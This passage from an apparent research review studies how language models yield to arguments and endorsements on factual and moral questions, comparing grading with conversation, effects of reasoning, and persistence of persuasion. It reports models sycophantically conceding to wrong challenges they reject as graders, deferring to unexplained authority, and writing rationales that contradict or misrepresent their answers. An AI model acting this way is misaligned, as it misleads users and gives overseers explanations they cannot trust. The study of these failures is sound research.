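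Seven of the eight models accepted challenges more often in conversation, and the overall difference was statistically significant for five of them. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, accepted them less often.

The wrong challenges give a rough way to separate the two explanations. On average, the models gave in to 45% of them in conversation but chose only 31% as graders. So in at least 14% of cases, a model gave in to a wrong answer that it rejected when grading. Inability to tell the answers apart could explain at most the other 31%. The proportions varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 80% of the wrong challenges, and GPT-4.1 gave in to 24%. The cases where the model gave in to an answer it rejected as a grader made up at least 37% of all wrong challenges for Llama and at least 10% for GPT-4.1.

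The models yielded more readily in conversation, but they were not much less selective. As graders, they chose right challenges 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 21 points in conversation. Nearly all of this decline came from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which accepted about 90% of right challenges in conversation, leaving little room for a larger gap. In log-odds, even their gaps barely shrank (from 1.10 to 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 1.51 to 1.41 for Llama 4 Scout).

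The Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported far fewer changes of view as an observer than as the poster, but the gap between successful and failed replies narrowed only from 8.8 to 6.4 points. In both experiments, the setting had a large effect on how readily a model yielded but a small effect on how well it distinguished stronger arguments from weaker ones.

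### Detailed reasoning and casual feedback

A model can accept right challenges more often than wrong ones without responding to better arguments. It may be less sure of its wrong answers and so give them up more easily, whatever the challenger says. Kim and Khashabi's other conditions suggest that this explains much of the gap. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Challenge in conversation | Wrong challenge accepted | Right challenge accepted | Gap (points) |
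|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.3 |
| Formal, half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.2 |
| Casual, one specific objection | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.7 |
| Casual, "Are you sure?" with another answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Casual, "The answer should be" with another answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.2 |

Adding the full reasoning to a formal challenge raised acceptance by 35 points when the challenge was right and by 29 points when it was wrong, so most of the reasoning's persuasive effect did not depend on the challenge being right. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong challenges was already 15 points when the models saw no reasoning, and a casual "Are you sure?" produced as large a gap as a complete argument.

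Bluntly telling the model what the answer should be was more effective than any reasoning, succeeding 84.5% of the time overall, compared with 56.1% for full reasoning and 24.1% for a formal challenge that gave only the answer. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive style. But the formal challenges also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, and the casual ones did not, so they differed in more than tone. "Are you sure?" was just as casual but succeeded only 53.8% of the time, which suggests that confidence mattered more than informality. By contrast, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further for a hesitant user than for a certain one.

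Kim and Khashabi also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides out of 25 points in 319 cases. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer when the tested model gave in, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate sign that better reasoning persuaded the model more often. Part of the difference may reflect correctness, though, because a grader that can solve a question will tend to mark down an argument for the wrong answer.

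Kim and Khashabi report that, in the conversation logs, models that yielded to a challenge seldom apologised and instead distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit it. If so, the conversation may have changed how some models assessed the opposing argument, rather than making them concede to one they still considered worse.

### Training a model to argue better

If poor grading were the main problem, training a model to produce and recognise good arguments might make its moral verdicts more reliable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried this with the smaller Gemma model. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model had to resolve each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian or utilitarian.

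For each dilemma and standpoint, the model wrote eight answers. It then compared every pair in both orders, for 56 comparisons, and training rewarded the answers the model preferred. The reward applied only to the final answer, not directly to the reasoning before it, which the researchers call the model's thinking.

Training changed the model's style under every ethical standpoint. The model wrote shorter sentences and used "thus" more often. It stated more obligations, using "must" and "should" more, and offered fewer justifications and concessions, using words such as "because" and "though" less. It also used words such as "may" and "might" more, so the researchers do not describe the new style as dogmatic.

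They then tested the model on three collections of moral questions that it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing, scored by the model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing, scored by the larger Gemma model | 54.3% | 58.6% |
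| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas depended on the order of the options less than half as often. Its sycophancy hardly changed, and it became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem, though the two scorers disagree so much about how often this happened that only the direction of the change is informative. Its grading became less consistent. When the trained model compared the crowd-rated arguments again, its choice changed with their order for 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

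In another run, the reward acted on the model's thinking as well as its answers. This version was about as consistent as the main one when the options swapped places, and it recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on the fables. But it was 3.7 points more sycophantic than the main version and accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often. Rewarding the thinking may not have caused the extra sycophancy, because a third run, which rewarded only the answers but used invented dilemmas, was 4.6 points more sycophantic than the main version. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of this size could also come from random variation between training runs.

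Training may have failed to reduce sycophancy partly because the model did not learn to argue better. No person assessed the trained model's arguments, and a model that grades its own work can reward a style it happens to favor. Even if the arguments did improve, sycophancy might not have fallen, because the model was learning to defend standpoints that the researchers had assigned, and someone who can argue well for either side may still be a poor judge of when to concede. The training dilemmas included no user with an opinion and no bad argument to reject, so the model was never rewarded for resisting either.

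De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the reward may even have encouraged the model to accept users' assumptions, because a model rewarded for firm verdicts needs premises and those already in the prompt are the easiest to use. They did not test this explanation. Their benchmarks also never presented a strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, so they would not have noticed if the model had become more or less responsive to the quality of arguments.

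### Grading and yielding on the same moral arguments

The evidence suggests that when models yield to a worse argument, they can tell it is worse if the gap in quality is large, but not if it is small. Current models agree with people about large differences in quality, and a model often gives in to a challenge in conversation that it rejects when asked to grade it. But this second finding comes almost entirely from questions with agreed answers. On a moral question, a model usually can't check an argument by solving the problem itself, so poor grading may explain more of the yielding.

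A search found no experiment in which the same model graded moral arguments and then responded to them in conversation. The closest is *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, in which models rated arguments about political policies and stated how much they supported each policy. Across the experimental conditions, the researchers correlated average support with how much higher the supporting arguments were rated than the opposing ones. For people, the correlation was 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in another. It was 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.65 and 0.31 for Claude 3 Haiku. The models' opinions followed their ratings less closely than people's did. These correlations don't show that the ratings led to the opinions, because a model that already supports a policy may rate the arguments for it more highly.

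The missing test would use many pairs of moral arguments like the one about children's photographs, some far apart in quality and others close. The experimenter would have the model grade each pair repeatedly, in both orders, without telling it what anyone believes. In separate conversations, a user would present one argument from the pair, or state the conclusion without a reason. For each pair *i*, let *g* be the model's own grade for the strong argument minus its grade for the weak one, and *q* the quality effect on its verdict. She could then fit the line

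q_i = α + β g_i

If the slope β were near zero despite large and stable differences in grades, the model could distinguish arguments by quality, but those differences would not affect its verdicts. If the grades barely differed on pairs that human judges find clearly unequal, the model would not be detecting the difference in quality. A positive α would mean that the strong arguments affect verdicts more even when the model grades both the same, perhaps because of their wording. The experimenter needs repeated grades because random variation in *g* pulls the estimated slope towards zero, which would make a model look more compliant than it is.

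A researcher could also ask the model to grade the weak argument again after yielding to it. If the grade stays low, the model has yielded to an argument it still rates as poor. A higher grade is harder to interpret, because the conversation may have changed the model's assessment before it yielded, or the model may be justifying a verdict it has already changed. The researcher could try to separate these explanations by asking for the grade just before the new verdict in some conversations, although that request might itself make the model examine the argument more closely.

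## Whether reasoning before answering makes argument quality count for more

Asking a model to grade an argument may make it examine the argument more closely, which could change how the argument affects its verdict. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that argument quality matters more to people who think about what they read. If the same is true of language models, argument quality should affect a model's verdict more when the model reasons before answering.

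### Crossing quality with reasoning

A test needs at least four conditions, because the experimenter has to present both the strong and the weak argument with and without reasoning. Let *s* and *w* be the average verdicts after the strong and the weak argument, with a subscript of 1 if the model reasoned first and 0 if it answered immediately. The theory predicts that the interaction

I = (s₁ − w₁) − (s₀ − w₀)

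is positive. It does not predict that reasoning makes a model harder to persuade overall. The table gives invented ratings of how wrong it would be to read the dead father's diaries, with a baseline verdict of 40 in every row.

| Condition | After weak argument | After strong argument | Average shift | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 58 | 62 | 20 | 4 |
| Reasoning, outcome A | 46 | 66 | 16 | 20 |
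| Reasoning, outcome B | 44 | 46 | 5 | 2 |
| Reasoning, outcome C | 70 | 74 | 32 | 4 |

The average shift falls in both A and B, so finding only that reasoning made the model less persuadable doesn't distinguish between them. In A, the model shifts less in response to the bad argument and more in response to the good one, as the theory predicts. In B, it hardly shifts in response to either, perhaps because its reasoning repeated the case for its first answer.

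Measuring an interaction also takes more sampled answers than measuring a quality effect. A 4-point quality effect reaches twice its standard error with about 1,200 answers per condition, as in the earlier example. A 4-point interaction needs about 2,400 in each of the four conditions, because it combines the sampling errors of four averages instead of two.

The experimenter should also add an expert endorsement to half of the conversations, as Petty and colleagues did in 1981. In their theory, a cue such as expertise should matter less as people scrutinize arguments more closely. If reasoning made the model respond more to both the endorsement and argument quality, a simpler explanation would be that reasoning makes it respond more to everything in the prompt.

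### What could stand in for elaboration

The cleanest stand-in for how much a model reasons is its reasoning budget, a limit on how much it may write before its answer. The experimenter can change this limit without changing the prompt, but only some models offer the setting. Asking for an explanation before the verdict works with almost any model. However, the instructions usually also specify what to think about, so they may change the direction of the model's reasoning as well as the amount.

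Unlike reasoning, a long irrelevant passage between the argument and the question might reduce the model's scrutiny of the argument, as background noise does for students. The passage might also make the model lose track of the case. If so, a smaller effect of argument quality would have little to do with persuasion.

With any of these methods, the experimenter needs to check separately that scrutiny changed. She could plant a flaw in the weak argument and, in other conversations with the same reasoning settings, ask the model to find it. If extra reasoning doesn't help the model find the flaw, an interaction of zero is no evidence against the theory. This check also answers O'Keefe's complaint that researchers can always defend the theory by deciding afterwards that nobody was paying attention.

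The legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis included judge models that did more or less reasoning. But it did not separate the effect of better points from that of better prose, so even a clear difference between those judges would not show that reasoning helps a model weigh reasons.

### Reasoning about endorsements

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan told models that experts or a majority favoured one answer to a moral question, and varied whether the models reasoned before answering. The ordinary prompt asked only for an answer. A chain-of-thought prompt asked for one or two short sentences of reasoning first. An independence prompt asked only for an answer, but told the model not to conform to outside consensus unless the evidence supported it. The table shows how often the strongest endorsements overturned moral answers that matched the benchmark's label (harmful changes)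 and answers that did not (beneficial changes).

| Model | Ordinary: harmful | Ordinary: beneficial | Reasoning: harmful | Reasoning: beneficial | Independence: harmful | Independence: beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 15.3% | 34.1% | 31.3% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 62.4% | 48.5% | 47.8% | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4% | 12.4% | 31.3% | 33.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
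| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.5% | 12.5% | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.4% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 38.9% | 28.5% | 33.3% |
| Average of all nine | 37.1% | 36.8% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 16.3% | 17.2% |

Reasoning raised the average rates of both beneficial and harmful compliance by about 14 points, and the independence prompt lowered both by about 20. The average ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance was 1.04 with the ordinary prompt, 1.01 with reasoning and 1.18 with the independence prompt. The last figure is high only because of Llama 3.2 1B, which almost never complied under that prompt. Without that model, the average is 0.98.

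The effect of reasoning varied more across models than the averages suggest. Kim and Flanigan write that reasoning increased harmful compliance in seven of the nine models, but their table shows an increase in six. Llama 3.2 1B accounts for about two-thirds of the average increase, and harmful compliance rose by only 5.4 points on average in the other eight models. The paper reports a p-value of 0.020 for the increase, but the same kind of test on the published rates gives about 0.10, even when one-sided.

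Expert endorsements overturned more of GPT-4o's moral answers when it reasoned for longer. Among answers that matched the label, they overturned 10% when it did no reasoning, 32% when it reasoned for one or two sentences, and 56% when it could reason at length.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the endorsements, because reasoning alone can change an answer, and in none of the listed conditions did a model reason without an endorsement. Such changes would tend to raise the harmful and beneficial rates together. But they can't explain Llama 3.2 1B's result, because a model that picked again at random between two options would change only about half of its answers.

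The experiment does not test the prediction about argument quality, because none of the endorsements contained an argument. Contrary to the prediction that cues matter less under scrutiny, they mattered more in six models, even though the chain-of-thought prompt told the models to ignore "irrelevant social noise". On factual questions, where the labels are more reliable, reasoning also reduced the average ratio from 1.58 to 1.18, so the models became less selective about which endorsements they followed.

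A defender of the theory could reply that an expert's opinion is some evidence, and that a model with no argument to examine had little else to consider. That reply is fair for expert endorsements in general, but it is less convincing here because the prompts neither identified the experts nor explained why they favoured the answer, and a careful reader would probably notice this.

### Why a rationale is weak evidence

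When a model reasons in writing, it often discusses the user's argument before changing its verdict. If it writes that the father relied on his daughter's promise and then raises its rating, that point may have caused the increase. But the model might have deferred to the user and written down the most respectable reason available. If its rating rises just as much after the weak argument, the point about reliance explains little of the increase.

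Sometimes a model's reasoning contradicts its answer. Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had abandoned an answer that matched the label. In 35% of those on factual questions, the model reached the right conclusion but then gave the wrong answer that the endorsement favoured. In one, the model correctly explained that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency, concluded that option B was wrong, and then answered B.

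Only 16% of the moral cases showed this conflict. In 82%, the reasoning led to the endorsed answer, which Kim and Flanigan interpret as the endorsement contaminating the reasoning. One model's reasoning was that staying up late to help a boss was morally acceptable because people commonly accept it. However, the classification depends on knowing which moral answer is correct, and the models' first answers matched the labels only about half the time. Reasoning that the endorsement did not influence could therefore also count as flawed if it led to an answer not labelled correct.

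Impressive moral language is an equally poor guide to what determined a verdict. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other models classify the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average stage only from 5.20 to 5.48, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

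The average stage also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, but the models' choices varied greatly. The models nearly always broke the relevant rule in the trolley problem and nearly always followed it in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. Across all responses, the association between the stage of the reasons and the choice was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kasat and colleagues report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that better fitted a lower stage. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the large models trained specifically to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

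This kind of mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not decisions, and someone can appeal to human dignity to defend either telling a patient the truth or withholding it. No one argued with the models, so the study covers only their first verdicts. Its clearest lesson for persuasion experiments is that a rationale that appeals to principles may look much the same whatever the model decides.

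A single rationale can also contain too many considerations for a reader to tell which one led to the verdict. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, according to how much the text relied on them. Depending on the model, the theory with the most points changed from one step to the next in 55.4% to 57.7% of cases. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of the rationales had the same leading theory throughout.

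These shifts don't necessarily indicate confusion. The leading theory most often received only about 35 points, so a small change in scoring could put another theory ahead, and the models were told in the third step to consider multiple perspectives. Three human annotators found the shifts logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. But if a rationale moves from duties to consequences and then to character, its text doesn't show which of these considerations, if removed, would have changed the verdict.

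Huang and colleagues then tried to persuade the two open models to abandon 40 of their judgments. The leading theory stayed the same throughout the rationale for half of these judgments and shifted within the rationale for the other half.

| Appeal | One leading theory | Shifting theories |
|---|---|---|
| Better consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Emotion | 70% | 85% |
| Authority | 95% | 100% |
| All three | 68% | 88% |

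The percentages show how often the models reported changing or modifying their judgments. The success of appeals to consequences, which come closest to giving a reason, varied most with the kind of rationale. This does not establish the predicted interaction, because a shifting rationale does not contain more reasoning, and all the appeals to consequences were meant to persuade, so there were no weak versions for comparison. Each appeal's figures also come from only 20 attempts per kind of rationale, on compressed models whose internal activations the researchers had altered. Appeals to authority almost always succeeded, which at least suggests that writing out four steps of reasoning does not stop a cue from swaying a model.

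### Whether the change lasts and affects behaviour

Petty and Cacioppo also predicted that attitudes changed through scrutiny last longer and guide behaviour better. If models worked this way, a verdict changed by a good argument should survive a distraction more often than one changed by an expert's endorsement.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied whether persuasion lasts and whether it affects a model's behaviour. They asked three small models to choose between opposing positions on controversial topics, such as whether social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Another model then wrote one persuasive sentence for the opposite position. The small model had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. The researchers asked for its position immediately afterwards and again after eight unrelated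 exchanges.

The published figures allow a calculation of how many of the initial changes survived those exchanges.

| Tactic | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 64% | 85% |
| Logical appeal | 75% | 92% |
| Evidence | 77% | 94% |
| Authority | 77% | 87% |
| Urgency | 73% | 91% |

In GPT-4.1 nano, changes produced by logic and evidence were no more durable than those produced by authority. In Mistral Nemo they were slightly more durable, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never went back to its original position.

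The test is weak because the tactics differed in style and nobody checked whether the "logical" sentences were good arguments. Persistence also means something different for a model. A student who still favours an examination a month later must rely on memory, but in this experiment the conversation still contained the model's own commitment to the new position. Wang and Koch found that an earlier answer attributed to the model can strongly influence its next one, so a change could persist whichever route had produced it.

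After the conversation, Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a web research or coding task unrelated to the persuasive topic, to test whether persuasion affected its behaviour. They call any such carry-over "persuasion propagation". The model spent 56% longer on web research after persuasion than after a neutral conversation with the same structure, but a third condition complicates this result.

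| Average time | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

In both tasks, the neutral conversation produced the most unusual behaviour. Whether the model had changed its position made little difference to the time it spent on web research, which was 95 seconds when it had and 98 when it had not. The researchers also found no reliable relationship between how easily a configuration of the model changed its position and how much its later behaviour shifted. The results are better evidence that any earlier conversation can affect a model's work than that persuasion does. They also show why experimenters who use irrelevant text as a distraction can't assume it has no effect.

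In a small additional experiment, GPT-4.1 nano answered a moral question about whether someone may skip the queue at a deli, either to refill a cup of tap water or to join a spouse who is already ordering. After an attempt to persuade it of the opposite judgment, it did a web research task. It adopted the opposite judgment in 47 of 120 runs (39%), compared with 65% in the main experiment on opinions. The moral prompt's warning that queue-jumping for convenience is usually impermissible may explain some of the difference.

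In those 47 runs, the model made 5.3 searches on average, compared with 7.2 in the runs where it kept its judgment and 3.9 in the runs with no persuasion. The runs where persuasion failed therefore differed most from the runs with no persuasion. The difference between 5.3 and 7.2 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the experiment used two versions of one scenario and a single research task, so it is best not to draw conclusions about moral persuasion from it.

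Petty and Cacioppo's prediction is about behaviour related to the attitude, which these tasks deliberately avoided. To test it, an experimenter could use either a strong or a weak argument to persuade a model that parents should not post photographs of their children, then have the user ask for help with a caption for such a post. If the theory is right, the model should object more often after the strong argument, even when both arguments have moved its verdict equally far. The experimenter would need to remove the earlier verdict from the conversation in both conditions, so that the model couldn't simply stay consistent with it.

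### Two rival explanations

A Bayesian account treats both arguments and endorsements as evidence. It predicts that argument quality will matter when the strong argument contains something the model had not already inferred, or when the choice of argument reveals something about the speaker. A latitude-of-acceptance account is based on the finding that people accommodate only views within a certain range of their own. It predicts that an argument's effect will depend on how far its conclusion is from the model's initial view. In its simplest form, this account implies that strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion will move a verdict equally far.

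The timing of the reasoning can help distinguish these accounts. A model that reasons about the diaries before the user argues may identify the father's reliance without prompting. Its baseline verdict will then reflect that point, so the user's raising it should add little. On the Bayesian account, early reasoning therefore tends to shrink the quality effect. The two-route theory gives no such reason to expect a reduction, since it holds that prior knowledge helps people scrutinise a message.

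| Account | Strong against weak argument | Reasoning after the argument | Reasoning before the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | Strong moves the verdict further | Gap grows | Gap stays or grows |
| Bayesian | Strong moves it further if it adds information | Gap may grow | Gap shrinks |
| Latitude of acceptance, simplest form | Equal shifts | Still equal | Still equal |

Better arguments, as measured by imperfect proxies, affected models somewhat more in the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. This counts against the simplest latitude account, but not decisively, because the stronger persuaders and the successful Reddit replies may have defended more moderate conclusions, which would have reduced the distance as well as improving the case. The account's main support is the distance effect that Wang and Koch found in most of their models, which is compatible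 with argument quality also mattering.

The Bayesian account best explains why recent models in the factual experiment by Shapira and colleagues followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. But models weigh evidence less accurately than this account implies. Gemma moved 2.6 times too far after opposing advice, and many legal rulings changed when only the order of the arguments changed. A looser version, in which models weigh evidence with large errors, fits these results but makes less definite predictions about the strong and weak arguments.

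The two-route theory makes the boldest prediction about argument quality but has the least direct support. Models that reasoned often became more responsive to endorsements, contrary to the theory's prediction about such cues, and the persistence results did not distinguish the effect of logic from that of authority. Neither finding tests whether reasoning makes strong moral arguments more persuasive relative to weak ones. For now, the theory is more useful for designing experiments than for explaining why models change their verdicts.
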